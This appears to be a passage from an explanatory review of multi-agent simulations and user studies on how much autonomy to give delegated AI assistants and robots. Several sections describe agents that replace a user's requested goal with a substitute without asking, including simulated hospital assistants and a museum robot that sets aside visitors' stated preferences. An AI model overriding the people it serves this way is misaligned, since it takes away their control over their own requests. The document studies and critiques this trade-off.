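After every delivery, the assistant also receives a numerical reward that reflects whether it met a goal the patient may not yet know about, which would be hard to find out in reality. Marta's travel assistant would have to use her later bookings or her comments about the trip to work out whether she had liked the quiet carriage. The simulation therefore probably makes implicit goals easier to discover than in reality.

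### How a willing partner uses up patience

A partner that accepts every request may leave the patient waiting behind other people's requests. The table applies the patience formula to partners with different queues. It assumes that each task ahead takes its full time and nothing else interrupts the partner.

| Tasks ahead in the queue | Fast partner | Slow partner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 steps, 97% of patience left | 15 steps, 75% left |
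| One | 10 steps, 89% left | 30 steps, none left |
| Two | 15 steps, 75% left | 45 steps, too late |

Even with the longest queue, a fast partner leaves the patient no worse off than a slow partner that starts immediately. If a slow partner has one task ahead of the delivery, the delivery becomes worthless, and two tasks lead to a cancellation. In practice the waits vary more than this, because a task ahead may be half finished, or the partner's own patient may need treatment and then ask for something.

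An unwilling partner that is busy refuses at once, so the assistant can try another before the patient's patience runs out. A willing partner accepts even when it is busy, and the assistant may not discover for some time that it chose poorly. It can withdraw the request and try another partner, but there is seldom time for this when partners are slow. If it withdrew after ten steps and found another slow partner that was free, the patient would wait 25 steps in total and have 31% of his patience left.

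The situations in the assistants' tables do not include the length of a partner's queue. An assistant can therefore learn that a partner is slow on average, but not that it is busy now. Some of the harm from willing partners may come from this missing information, and giving assistants an estimated delivery time might remove that harm without restricting their freedom. The simulation does not include that option.

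### What each kind of freedom added

The table gives average scores for some of the groups with 60 patients. In every row but the last, the description applies to all the assistants in the hospital, including the patient's own.

| Assistants | Explicit: zero | Explicit: realization | Explicit: meta-level | Implicit: zero | Implicit: realization | Implicit: meta-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
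| Careful, fast, unwilling | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.49 | −0.28 | −0.09 | 0.64 |
| Careful, fast, willing | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.48 | −0.28 | −0.14 | 0.35 |
| Careful, slow, unwilling | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| Careful, slow, willing | −0.18 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.29 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| Careless, slow, willing | −0.93 | −0.85 | −0.89 | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Random mixture | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.32 | −0.23 | 0.13 |

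Patients were more likely to get what they asked for when assistants could pass requests to each other. Among careful, fast, unwilling assistants, this permission raised the explicit score from 0.07 to 0.48, and permission to change the goal added only another 0.01. Averaging the published scores over all eight combinations of care, speed and willingness gives an explicit score of −0.44 for zero autonomy and about −0.22 for both realization and meta-level autonomy, so the freedom to change goals made almost no difference to explicit satisfaction overall.

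The level of autonomy made a large difference to implicit satisfaction. The same averages are −0.32 for zero autonomy, −0.23 for realization autonomy and about 0.15 for meta-level autonomy. A delivery can score at most 1 and a miss scores below zero, so the 0.64 in the top row means that the patient received something that met the implicit goal in at least 64% of requests. Under zero autonomy, the −0.28 in the same row means that this happened in no more than about 37%.

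This is unsurprising, because an assistant that brings only what Luca asks for can satisfy his implicit goal only when he happens to ask for the right thing. One that may bring something else can try different resources and remember which worked. The simulation also shows how strongly the benefit depends on competence. With careful, unwilling assistants, meta-level autonomy raised implicit satisfaction by 0.73 over realization autonomy when they were fast, but by only 0.22 when they were slow.

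Stella and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in each score across all the runs (its variance) is associated with each characteristic of the assistants. The ranges below combine their 95% confidence intervals for the two hospital sizes.

| Characteristic | Explicit satisfaction | Implicit satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Care in handling | 70–76% | 3–5% |
| Speed | 11–17% | 8–16% |
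| Autonomy | 4–7% | 47–58% |
| Autonomy and speed in combination | 1–2% | 12–17% |

These percentages depend on how far apart the designers set the careful and careless assistants, so they don't show that care in general matters ten times as much as autonomy for getting people what they ask for. A careless assistant here damages 19 deliveries out of 20, a rate few real services could sustain. If it had damaged only one in five, care would have accounted for much less of the variation and the other characteristics for more.

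Willingness accounts for very little of the variation overall, at most about 1% in implicit satisfaction. Yet in the top two rows of the results, replacing unwilling assistants with willing ones lowers the implicit score under meta-level autonomy from 0.64 to 0.35. The overall effect is small because willingness makes no difference to assistants that never delegate and little to those that delegate less often. The implicit score does not include patience, so the fall must come from fewer deliveries of the right resource, either because patients cancelled or because assistants settled for something else.

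### When freedom to change the goal lowered the explicit score

With 60 slow assistants, meta-level autonomy gave a lower explicit score than realization autonomy in three of the four combinations of care and willingness. The difference was largest for careful, willing assistants, where the score was −0.08 with meta-level autonomy and −0.03 with realization autonomy. These results are the study's main evidence that letting assistants revise goals can make it harder for people to get what they asked for.

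The difference is small. Two more cancellations per 100 requests would account for it if a delivery by a slow assistant scores about 0.4 and a cancellation scores −2. In the same group, implicit satisfaction rose from −0.24 to −0.12, which corresponds to six to twelve more requests per 100 that met the implicit goal. Many patients would accept that exchange, but a patient who really wanted the puzzle might not.

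The loss did not appear with 24 patients. Stella and colleagues found no significant difference in explicit satisfaction between realization and meta-level autonomy, but the average was slightly higher under meta-level autonomy in all eight combinations. If the two were equal, all eight differences would point in the same direction only about once in 128 times.

A larger pool of partners lowered the scores of slow assistants that could change the goal. When the number of patients rose from 24 to 60, their explicit scores fell by 0.06 to 0.09 in all four slow conditions. The scores of slow assistants with realization autonomy changed by no more than 0.04. Stella and colleagues attribute the drop to delays, because assistants with more freedom draw on a larger pool of slow partners that accept tasks and put them on hold.

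The number of delegations fits this explanation. In the careful, slow, willing group with 60 patients, assistants with meta-level autonomy averaged 4,648 delegations, compared with 1,081 under realization autonomy. An assistant that may bring anything admissible can use almost any partner, while one that may bring only a puzzle is limited to partners that have puzzles. Allowing assistants to change the goal therefore also allows them to add more work to other assistants' queues.

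The results therefore describe a hospital in which every assistant has the same freedom. They do not show what would happen if only Luca's assistant could change goals. It might do very well, because the other assistants would send fewer requests and the queues would be shorter. If all the patients then wanted the same freedom for their assistants, they could all wait longer. An assistant's developer, who sees only its own users, would have little reason to notice this.

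With 60 assistants, speed removed the trade-off. Fast assistants got a higher explicit score with meta-level autonomy than with realization autonomy in all four combinations, by 0.01 to 0.04, and much higher implicit satisfaction. Carefulness did not have the same effect. Even careless assistants did better with meta-level autonomy if they were fast, although their patients were still unhappy, with an explicit score of −0.41.

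### Mixed partners

In the second experiment, an assistant might have both a careless partner that accepts everything and a careful one that does not. With 60 patients, meta-level autonomy scored higher than realization autonomy on both explicit satisfaction (−0.12 compared with −0.16) and implicit satisfaction (0.13 compared with −0.23). With 24 patients, the difference in explicit satisfaction was not significant, but implicit satisfaction was again much higher with meta-level autonomy (0.10 compared with −0.24).

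One plausible reason is that a wider choice of partners helps when they differ, but not when they are all equally slow. If the only assistant with puzzles is slow and careless, an assistant with realization autonomy has no good way to get one, but an assistant with meta-level autonomy can bring a comic from a better partner instead.

Stella and colleagues also examine the assistants' estimates of how well it works to rely on each partner. The middle half of these estimates spanned a range 12 to 13 times as wide under meta-level autonomy as under realization autonomy. This spread reflects how many partners an assistant has tried as well as how well it can tell them apart, so it does not prove that freer assistants become better judges of their partners. Every estimate starts at zero and stays there until the assistant tries that partner, and assistants with realization autonomy try fewer.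 The researchers point out that untried partners help explain why these assistants' estimates cluster.

### Testing the reading of the trade-off

The conclusion that meta-level autonomy can be harmful depends on which score is used. The case that counts most against it is the careful, slow, willing group with 60 patients. I applied the assistants' training reward formula to the published averages for this group, a calculation that is not in the study. The result is −0.08 + 2 × (−0.12), or −0.32, for meta-level autonomy and −0.03 + 2 × (−0.24), or −0.51, for realization autonomy, so meta-level autonomy scored better by this formula.

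Let *w* be the weight on implicit satisfaction, which is 2 in the simulation. Realization autonomy comes out ahead only if

−0.03 − 0.24*w* > −0.08 − 0.12*w*,

which means that *w* must be below about 0.42. Rounding in the published scores alone could move this threshold anywhere between 0.31 and 0.55. For careless, slow, willing assistants the same calculation gives 0.29, and for careless, slow, unwilling ones 0.14. A patient would have to care much less about discovering new preferences than about getting what he asked for before realization autonomy was the better choice.

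Some delegators want exactly what they asked for. If Marta needs a particular document by noon, she gains nothing from learning that she would have enjoyed a different one. For her, an assistant trained on this reward is biased in the economists' sense. Users should therefore be able to set the weight on implicit satisfaction, rather than have it fixed in the training formula.

The calculation applies only to assistants that learned with a weight of 2. With a weight of 0.2, they would have learned to revise fewer requests, and both scores would be different. In principle, an assistant with meta-level autonomy can do everything that one with realization autonomy can, so the extra freedom could not lower its score if it sought only explicit satisfaction, learned perfectly and did not compete with others for partners.

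The double weight cannot fully explain the loss, though. For careful, slow, willing assistants with meta-level autonomy, the explicit score fell from 0.01 with 24 patients to −0.08 with 60, and the implicit score fell from −0.06 to −0.12. Since both fell, the assistants in the larger hospital were not simply giving up one kind of satisfaction for the other. Either they were getting in each other's way or they had not learned to choose well among 59 possible partners.

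The learning may be at fault. Stella and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm on simulated hospitals with 24 assistants, all with meta-level autonomy and either the highest trustworthiness or random trustworthiness. They never tuned it for 60 slow assistants. Even with 24 assistants, the share whose estimates settled ranged from about 40% to 100%, depending on the settings and the run.

The assistants may also stop exploring too soon. The chance of a random choice starts at 100% and falls to about 14% after ten updates and below 0.1% after 20. If each update corresponds to one request, random exploration is practically over before an assistant could try half of its 59 partners. After that, it will usually try a new partner only if its estimates for the familiar ones fall below zero, the starting estimate for untried partners. Rerunning the experiment with a slower decline in random choices,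 or with assistants that could see each other's queues, would help to separate the effects of poor learning from those of crowding.

### Patients who get used to substitutes

The explicit score is supposed to reflect the patient's objection when an assistant changes a request, but in several ways it reflects that objection less and less as the run goes on.

A change becomes less surprising the more often it happens. When Luca dislikes changes and gets a comic instead of a puzzle one time in six, the comic scores 0.29. If his assistant brings a comic every time he asks for a puzzle, the surprise falls to zero and the comic scores its full value of 0.5. The model therefore penalizes an assistant for overriding Luca occasionally, but not for always overriding him. This makes some sense as an account of surprise, but someone whose requests never have any effect could still object without being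 surprised.

Luca also changes what he asks for. After an initial period of random requests, each patient asks for the resource with the highest expected utility, which is its value multiplied by the chance of getting it. Suppose Luca values a puzzle at 0.8 but gets one only 30% of the time, while he values a comic at 0.5 and gets one 90% of the time. The expected utility is 0.24 for the puzzle and 0.45 for the comic, so he starts asking for comics. When he gets one, the simulation records that his assistant has met his explicit goal. Because the published averages come from the end of each run, they describe patients who have adjusted to what their assistants are willing and able to bring.

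If the comic meets Luca's implicit goal, each delivery also raises its value to him by 0.1, so after three deliveries he likes it as much as he originally liked the puzzle. In the simulation, this represents Luca discovering what he had wanted all along, which is true because the simulation assigns him the implicit goal at the start. An outside observer would see the same pattern if an assistant had gradually changed his tastes to suit what was easy to deliver, and real people have no assigned goal that could show which had happened.

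For patients who dislike changes, the model penalizes a substitute that is better than the requested resource by less than 0.15. The penalty is half the improvement multiplied by the surprise. Surprise cannot exceed 2, so the penalty can at most cancel the improvement. Apart from any difference in waiting time, even a patient who hates surprises never scores a slightly better substitute below the resource he requested. Like Milli and colleagues' model, the simulation assigns no value to permission itself.

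The number of estimates suggests that an assistant revising a goal may be closer to ignoring the request than interpreting it. Stella and colleagues report 106,200 estimates in their analysis of the 60-patient hospital, which is exactly 60 × 59 × 30, or one for each assistant's view of each other assistant in each run. The assistants seem not to make separate estimates for different requests. Once an assistant with meta-level autonomy had found a good partner, it would then tend to prefer that partner's resource, whether Luca had asked for a puzzle or a snack. A better assistant would learn that Luca is happy to have a comic instead of a puzzle but not instead of a snack.

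The assistants change goals without asking, so an obvious next experiment would be to have them ask first. If asking took one step, a patient waiting for a slow delivery would have 72% of his patience left instead of 75%. Luca could agree to try a comic even though he couldn't confirm an implicit goal he didn't know he had. The results can't show whether assistants that asked would discover as many implicit goals as those that acted without asking.

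### How firm the results are

Stella and colleagues compare groups that differ in one respect, such as autonomy or speed. Making every such comparison on both scores takes 288 *t*-tests. With the usual 5% threshold, about 14 of them would appear significant by chance even if nothing made any difference, and the researchers report no correction for this. The gains in implicit satisfaction are large enough to remain convincing, but the individual losses in explicit satisfaction are less certain. Averaged over the four slow conditions with 60 patients, however, the loss from meta-level autonomy is about 0.03, a little over three times its standard error, so this small loss is probably real.

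Some of the reported effects are also smaller than their effect sizes suggest. For careful, slow assistants with meta-level autonomy in the larger hospital, willingness lowers explicit satisfaction from −0.02 to −0.08, with an effect size of 0.85, which researchers would usually call large. Effect size here compares the difference with the variation between runs. Each run averages over 60 patients, so runs vary little, and even a difference of 0.06, which an individual patient might never notice, produces a large effect size.

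The main experiment cannot separate the competence of a patient's own assistant from that of its partners, because all the assistants in a run are alike. Stella and colleagues write that meta-level autonomy suffers from incompetent partners, but in those runs the assistant making the decisions is equally incompetent. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a fast assistant should have meta-level autonomy when its partners are slow, which matters to anyone whose capable assistant must deal with other companies' worse ones. The mixed hospital contains such pairings, but the published satisfaction scores average over them.

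No assistant in the simulation may change the goal unless it may also delegate. The simulation therefore doesn't test an arrangement like that of Marta's employer, who insists on one website but leaves the choice of train open. Each level of autonomy adds a permission to those of the level below, so the gains from meta-level autonomy may depend on being allowed both to delegate and to change the goal.

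The simulation's most important omission is assistants with bad motives. Its worst partner is slow and clumsy and accepts too much work. No assistant favors resources that benefit its developer, and none misreports what it has done. The simulation also allows assistants to substitute only admissible goals. Its comparison of meta-level autonomy with the alternatives therefore leaves out two of the main reasons for refusing such autonomy.

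Stella and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real hospital data and fixed the length of treatments and the distances that assistants travel. TrustPACTX's *Design of the Hybrid Society Humans-Autonomous Systems*, a project that helped fund the work, may eventually supply better evidence. It plans to test assistants with diabetic patients in Chieti and with adults who have high blood pressure in L'Aquila. Its examples of practical help include adjusting a patient's therapy, where an unsuitable substitute could do far more harm than an unwanted comic.

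## Simulations of choosing whom to rely on

In the simulated hospital, permission to pass work on helped much more when the partners were fast and careful. Several earlier simulations cover that permission in more detail, varying how selective agents are about partners, how readily agents help one another, and who makes decisions for a group. None of them lets a delegate change the goal, so they involve realization autonomy at most.

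### Needing a partner and trusting it

Suppose only one ticket agency still has seats on Marta's 8:05. Her assistant then depends on that agency's program, whether or not it has this information. In *Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies* (2023), Falcone and Sapienza say that one agent objectively depends on another for a task if the task requires actions, plans or resources that the other has and that the first lacks or is less well placed to use. A dependence network is the set of all these relations in a group.

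Agents can act only on the dependences they believe exist, which Falcone and Sapienza call subjective. If the assistant has never heard of the agency, it will report failure even though help was available. If it wrongly believes that only the agency sells the ticket, it may pay an unnecessary fee. When two agents each need something from the other, they have a mutual dependence and can trade favors.

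Needing a partner is no reason to expect it to succeed. In the simulations by Falcone and Sapienza, each agent therefore has its own trust threshold, a value for the σ that Falcone and Castelfranchi left open, and relies on a partner only if it estimates the partner's competence, or chance of success, to be higher. After *s* observed successes and *f* failures, the estimate is

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

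This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record so far. A partner with no record gets an estimate of 0.5. An agent with a threshold of 0.25 will try such a partner, but will reject it if its first two tasks fail, because the estimate then falls to 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent must first see one success. With a threshold of 0.75, it must see three in a row, so it has to watch partners do other work before relying on them.

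The threshold does not account for how much evidence there is. One success and no failures give an estimate of two-thirds, and so do 19 successes and nine failures, although the second record is a much better guide to what the partner will do next.

Falcone and Sapienza also assume that no agent is malicious. An agent may refuse to give up something it needs, but it never cheats, so "trustworthy" in these simulations means only "competent".

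### When a weak partner is better than none

In the 2023 study, six agents share 32 blocks of various shapes, colors and weights. Three agents represent humans, who can move only cylinders and cones, and three represent robots, which can move only cubes and spheres. Each agent tries to stack two blue blocks and place two light ones on a table, for a maximum of six points. The agents post their requests on a shared board and look for favors to trade. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

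| Trust threshold | Score | Tasks completed | Share of tasks delegated | Success rate when delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 13.31 | 32% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 13.0 | 18% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 1.27 | 12.64 | 6% | 76% |

The least selective agents scored highest, even though almost half of the tasks they delegated failed. A failure lost them a turn but no money, and they could try again. If an agent can't do a task itself, a partner that succeeds 40% of the time gives it a 78% chance of at least one success in three attempts, while rejecting that partner leaves it with no chance.

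A formula that is not in the study shows how much the missing penalty matters. If success is worth *V* to the delegator, each attempt costs her *c*, and the partner succeeds with probability *p*, then an attempt is worth *pV* − *c*. If she has no other way to get the task done, she should use the partner whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*V*. When attempts are free, she should use any partner that has some chance of success. If having the ticket is worth 20 euros to Marta and each attempt costs her five, she should accept a seller that succeeds more than 25% of the time. If each attempt costs her 15, the threshold rises to 75%.

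The agents in this experiment also asked their most trusted partner first. A low threshold only gave them extra partners to fall back on when better ones refused. In a second experiment, Falcone and Sapienza let each agent rely on others only once and had it choose at random among the partners above its threshold. The most selective agents now scored highest, but only narrowly (1.25 to 1.21). Because the researchers made both changes together, the experiment does not show which one reversed the order. Random choice is a plausible cause, since it can lead an agent with a low threshold to a bad partner while a good one is available.

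A third experiment kept these restrictions but had three agents that succeeded 90% of the time and three that succeeded 40% of the time. Selective agents had 78% of their delegated tasks done successfully, compared with 63% for undemanding agents, but their final scores were close, at 1.57 and 1.55 respectively. Agents delegated so little that even a large difference in partner quality hardly affected the score.

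### When delegation costs money

Sapienza and Falcone, in *Exploring the Dynamics of Learned, Pre-existing, and Partial Knowledge in Dependence Networks* (2024), added the missing cost and increased the number of agents to 30. Each agent starts with two of the 125 blocks and 10 units of capital. It pays when it delegates and earns when it works for others, and blocks become more expensive as they become scarce, up to five units. A goal specifies two of a block's three characteristics, such as "red and heavy". An agent that completes a goal scores one point and receives a new goal.

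Sapienza and Falcone assigned competence and thresholds at random and again averaged 1,000 runs. In half of the comparison, the agents first had a training period to learn about one another.

| Trust threshold | Goals, no training | Spending, no training | Final capital, no training | Goals, trained | Spending, trained | Final capital, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.41 | 11.04 | 7.63 | 3.25 | 9.94 | 7.76 |
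| 0.5 | 3.22 | 8.77 | 9.20 | 3.03 | 7.84 | 9.22 |
| 0.75 | 2.31 | 4.37 | 13.17 | 2.49 | 4.07 | 13.03 |

Without training, the least selective agents (low threshold) completed 48% more goals than the most selective ones (high threshold) but ended with 42% less capital. Agents with the middle threshold completed 0.91 more goals than those with the high threshold and ended with 3.97 fewer units of capital, a loss of about 4.4 units per extra goal. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one lost about 8.3 units per extra goal. The high threshold is therefore best if a goal is worth less than 4.4 units, the middle one if it is worth between 4.4 and 8.3, and the low one if it is worth more than 8.3.

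These figures probably make undemanding agents look more wasteful than they need to be, because the agents chose at random among all partners above their thresholds, as in the second experiment of 2023. An agent that accepted weak partners only when strong ones were unavailable could have completed many of the same goals with less waste. All the agents also competed for the same blocks, so the results do not show what would happen if every agent adopted the low threshold.

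More competent agents did better because they could do more of their own work and earned almost twice as much from others. The more competent half of the agents completed 3.48 goals on average and ended with 12.56 units, while the other half completed 2.50 and ended with 7.50.

### What it costs to learn about partners

Training lowered average spending from about 8.1 units to 7.3. Sapienza and Falcone attribute the difference to the failed delegations through which untrained agents learn whom to trust. Trained agents also chose better partners. They delegated 3.0 times as many tasks to the more competent half as to the other half, compared with 2.2 times for untrained agents.

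Spending per goal fell by about 8%, but the agents completed slightly fewer goals on average, 2.93 instead of 2.99. The group as a whole did not save money, because agents pay one another and total capital hardly changes. Much of what trained agents saved was income that weaker partners no longer received. Marta would still regard her payment for a failed booking as a loss, even if the money went to a ticket agency.

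Agents can also be unaware that suitable partners exist. In a second experiment, Sapienza and Falcone let some agents see only part of the world, with only some of its blocks and other agents. When half of the agents could see only a quarter of the world, they completed 0.85 goals each, while the fully informed half completed 3.52. The average had been 2.99 when everyone was fully informed, so the informed agents gained about 0.5 goals each and the others lost about 2.1. Agents that could see half of the world completed 1.81 goals, and those that could see three-quarters completed about 2.4.

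Sapienza and Falcone also report a total score that adds goals to final capital. Agents that saw a quarter of the world scored higher than the informed ones (12.65 compared with 11.73) because they kept their money, having found so few partners to pay. The score counts each goal as one unit of capital, so an agent can score well by doing little. For a delegator who wants her task done, the number of completed goals is much more informative.

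### Adjusting how readily agents help

A competent agent can help only if it accepts the request. *Towards Collaborative Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, 2017) represents willingness as the probability that an agent accepts a request for help. Its simulations have 10 or 30 agents and 10 kinds of task. Some tasks depend on help from another agent, and an agent that gets no help tries alone and succeeds 30% of the time. An agent that accepts a request while it is working permanently abandons its current task.

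When 10% of tasks needed help, agents that never helped completed about 30% of those tasks. More willing agents completed noticeably more, and the share of tasks they dropped hardly changed. When every task needed help, completion was again about 30%, because a helper had to drop its own task to take on another's, and that task needed help too. Willingness to help increased the number of completed tasks only while the agents had spare capacity.

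Frasheri and colleagues then let agents adjust their willingness. An agent that had dropped more than 70% of its tasks lowered its willingness by 0.05, and one that had dropped less than 30% raised it by the same amount. Between those limits, an agent raised its willingness if its record was improving and lowered it if the record was getting worse. Adjustment increased completion when few tasks needed help, and the increase was largest when every agent adjusted. It could not prevent the collapse when every task needed help. One agent became less willing when 75% of tasks needed help, and another became more willing when 50% did. The agents could roughly estimate how busy the group was from their own dropped tasks, without a central controller.

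In *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations* (2018), the same researchers added a willingness to ask for help and tested whether helpful agents could protect themselves from selfish ones. Each agent recorded how often others had accepted its requests, and became more willing to help those that usually had. If a requester had usually refused, the agent cut its willingness to help to as little as 10% when the group was mostly unhelpful, but gave the requester a few more chances first when the group was mostly helpful.

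With this rule, a helpful agent among selfish ones went from working mainly on their tasks to working mainly on its own tasks. A selfish agent in a group of 10 completed fewer of the tasks it needed help with. In a group of 30, it did well for longer because it had more agents to exploit before they all learned to refuse. When half the group was selfish, helpful agents did better on average than selfish ones, but worse than in a mostly helpful group, partly because they kept sending some requests to agents that refused.

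The record counts whether a partner agreed to help but not whether the help worked, a serious flaw that Frasheri and colleagues acknowledge. A partner that accepts every request and fails at most of them would have an excellent record. The Beta estimate measures success but not how likely a partner is to agree. Marta's assistant would need both measures to choose a ticket agency sensibly.

*Comparison Between Static and Dynamic Willingness to Interact in Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (2018), by the same three researchers, compares two ways for an agent to update its willingness. The agent can start each adjustment from its original setting or from the result of the last adjustment. Both did better than fixed willingness, but agents completed the most tasks that needed help when they started from the original setting, at least for some settings. An adaptive agent's behavior therefore does not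 necessarily have to drift further from the original setting with every interaction.

### Changing who decides

In the simulations above, each agent decides for itself whom to ask and whom to help. In *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, Martin and Barber (2006) instead let a group of agents change who makes its decisions. In their simulation, agents on three ships choose radar frequencies to minimize interference. Each agent can decide alone, one can command the others, or all three can propose solutions and vote. Two other arrangements pair two of the agents and leave the third to decide alone. Deciding alone takes one round of processing, commanding takes two and voting takes three, but voting lets the agents share information and may produce a better solution.

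Martin and Barber tested all five arrangements in 72 situations, which differed in whether the agents could communicate, whether they could sense one another's positions, how interference spread, and how far apart the ships were. They ran each combination 200 times. Having every agent act alone was best in 44% of situations. Having all three vote was best in 13%, as was having one agent command another while the third acted alone. Having one agent command both others was best in 4%. In the remaining 26%, no single arrangement was best.

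They then ran 20 longer scenarios in which the situation changed 26 times. In every scenario, agents that switched arrangements had less interference than agents with any fixed arrangement, even though switching interrupted solutions in progress. Agents that switched at random also did worse, so switching alone did not explain the lower interference.

The switching agents had an unusual advantage because they could look up how well each arrangement had performed in each situation. Martin and Barber report that simple rules gave similar results in other experiments. They expect switching to help only if different arrangements work best in different situations, by a useful margin, and situations last long enough for the agents to respond.

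Martin and Barber made the agents identical to exclude differences in trust and capability, so the experiment provides no evidence about partner quality. Falcone and Castelfranchi explain changes in a delegate's autonomy mainly by changes in trust or confidence, but here agents gained from giving up control and taking it back even though none was more competent than another. A broken radio link was enough for an agent to start deciding alone while still pursuing the same goal.

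## Experiments and surveys with people who delegate

Stella and colleagues used a formula to set how much their simulated patients minded getting something they hadn't asked for. Experiments and surveys can measure this in real people, though most record what people say about an agent rather than how much they let it do.

### A museum guide that changes the tour

In a pilot study, Cantucci and Falcone had 26 people visit a virtual museum with help from Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each visitor told the robot which artistic period they liked best, which periods didn't interest them, and how much detail they wanted. If the museum's curators considered the favorite period highly important, the robot gave literal help by opening a tour of it. If not, the robot looked for a more important tour, preferably in the same broad category, such as modern art, and opened that one without saying why.

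Cantucci and Falcone call the second behavior critical help, meaning that the robot changes the plan but not the goal. That description fits if the visitor's goal was an enjoyable tour, but if it was to see the Impressionists, a robot that opened the Romantic rooms had changed the goal too. Visitors knew that the robot would choose the tour, but nobody had warned them that it might set aside their stated preference.

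Eleven visitors got their favorite period and 15 got another one. They then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average answer | Favorite period | Another period |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the recommendation | 4.36 | 3.00 |
| Satisfaction with the quality of the artworks | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Surprise at the recommended period | 1.27 | 4.07 |

Cantucci and Falcone compare the groups statistically only on the first question. The other averages come from the individual answers they published. The second row is the most interesting because visitors who got a different period were much less satisfied with the robot's choice, though they liked the art about as much as the others did.

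The paper counts 73% of the 15 visitors who got another period as having rated the recommendation positively, including four who chose the midpoint. Seven scored it above the midpoint, and the other four gave the lowest possible score. The average of 3.00 therefore combines satisfied visitors with very dissatisfied ones. The scores may have depended on how far the robot departed from the request. Two visitors who asked for the Baroque got Caravaggio, who is usually counted as a Baroque painter, and gave scores of 5 and 4. A third who asked for the Baroque got fifteenth-century painting and gave a 1.

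With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in satisfaction runs from about 0.35 to 2.4 points, so the true difference could be slight or very large. The visitors' tastes also determined which kind of help they got, and a larger sample would not fix that. Everyone who asked for sixteenth-century Italian painting got it, and nobody who asked for Cubism did. The gap may exist because people who love Cubism are harder to please.

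Cantucci and Falcone (2022), in *Collaborative Autonomy*, add that the robot explained its choice at the end and let visitors answer again, which only six did. Two of the three who had received a different period reported higher satisfaction the second time. This is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to show that explanations work.

A later experiment removed the problem of taste. In *Redefining User Expectations*, Cantucci, Falcone and Marini (2023) gave 84 visitors to an exhibition hall in Rome both kinds of tour, in random order. The literal tour kept to the visitor's favorite period. The other tour could include important works from other periods, and it took into account how much crowding the visitor could tolerate. The software simulated crowds with background noise and spoiled images.

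When the robot departed from the request, satisfaction with the tour was about 12% higher, but satisfaction with the robot's choice was about 9% lower. People can evidently like the result of an agent's initiative and still dislike that the agent took it. Falcone and Castelfranchi predicted this conflict for a delegate that does something welcome without being entitled to.

Neither percentage is very reliable. Visitors rated how well the robot's choice suited the tastes they had stated, so a robot that looked beyond those tastes was likely to score lower. The 12% probably overstates the overall gain, because the analysis compares tours at equal levels of satisfaction with the robot, and departing from the stated tastes had lowered that satisfaction. The gain also appeared only among visitors who took the altered tour first, although the paper's discussion describes it as independent of the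 order.

### Competence and the freedom people say they would grant

In *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) examined what leads people to give a robot more freedom. They recruited 500 Italian adults online and kept 373 after removing those who had rushed or failed an attention check. Each participant directed a Nao robot, shown on video, to build a tower from four colored pieces.

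The researchers varied whether the robot completed the tower and whether it moved only the piece the participant had chosen or also moved the next one unasked, a form of overhelp. They also varied its attitude, making it either cheerful and cooperative or sullen, with complaints that moving pieces was boring.

Participants then imagined building another tower and chose how much of it they would direct themselves, from every piece to none. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 gives the robot the most freedom, the average was 3.91 for the competent robot and 2.64 for the incompetent one, a large difference of 0.88 standard deviations. The paper prints the scale in the opposite direction, but its conclusions make sense only if higher scores mean more freedom.

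Taking the initiative made no difference on average, because its effect depended on the robot's competence. Moving an extra piece raised the cheerful robot's score for how much freedom people would grant it from 3.27 to 4.15 when it was competent, but lowered the score from 3.03 to 2.16 when it was incompetent. For the sullen robot, initiative had no significant effect, but competence did, with scores averaging about 4.1 when it was competent and below 2.8 when it was incompetent. These figures contradict the paper's remark that people were indifferent to a disagreeable robot's competence.

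Cantucci and colleagues also separated cognitive trust, a judgment that the robot is capable, from affective trust, which is closer to liking it. A pleasant manner raised affective trust from 2.95 to 4.01 on a six-point scale, but only cognitive trust predicted how much freedom people would grant the robot. In the researchers' statistical model, cognitive trust accounted for a little under half of the effect of competence. The model as a whole explained only 18% of the variation in people's answers, so people differed a great deal for reasons it leaves out.

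This is good evidence that a visible success or failure changes how much control people say they want. It is weaker evidence about assistants like Marta's. The researchers compared complete success with complete failure, a much starker contrast than users would normally see between two products. The finished tower was on the screen throughout, so a robot that moved the next piece was only getting ahead in a shared plan, not changing the goal. Nobody built the second tower, so the study measured people's willingness to delegate rather than whether they did.

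### High trust, but with checking

Comparing different people does not show whether one person delegates more as her own trust rises. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, followed 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano, most of them in computer science, through seven tasks. For each task, participants watched a short video, read what they took to be an AI's answer to a question about it, and rated their trust from 0 to 4. They then said whether, if they needed a similar video summarized, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the output, or delegate fully.

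When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). For someone with a 20% chance of choosing full delegation at their usual level of trust, one more point would raise that chance to about 79%, with a range of 64% to 89% based on the confidence interval.

Despite this strong association, most people who trusted the AI still supervised it. Participants gave a trust rating of 3 or 4 in 217 trials and kept some control in 172 of them (79%), nearly always by choosing to check. Even at the highest rating, they chose checking 37 times and full delegation 27 times. They delegated fully only three times at a rating of 2 or below. A high trust rating is therefore a poor reason to remove a user's chance to check an agent's work.

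Willingness to delegate also grew during the session. The odds of a stronger choice rose by a factor of 1.22 with each task, or about 3.3 between the first task and the seventh, but trust showed no similar rise. The participants may have been learning, getting comfortable or getting tired, and Chiatti and colleagues can't tell which. If the pattern holds for real work, users could gradually give an agent more freedom without trusting it more.

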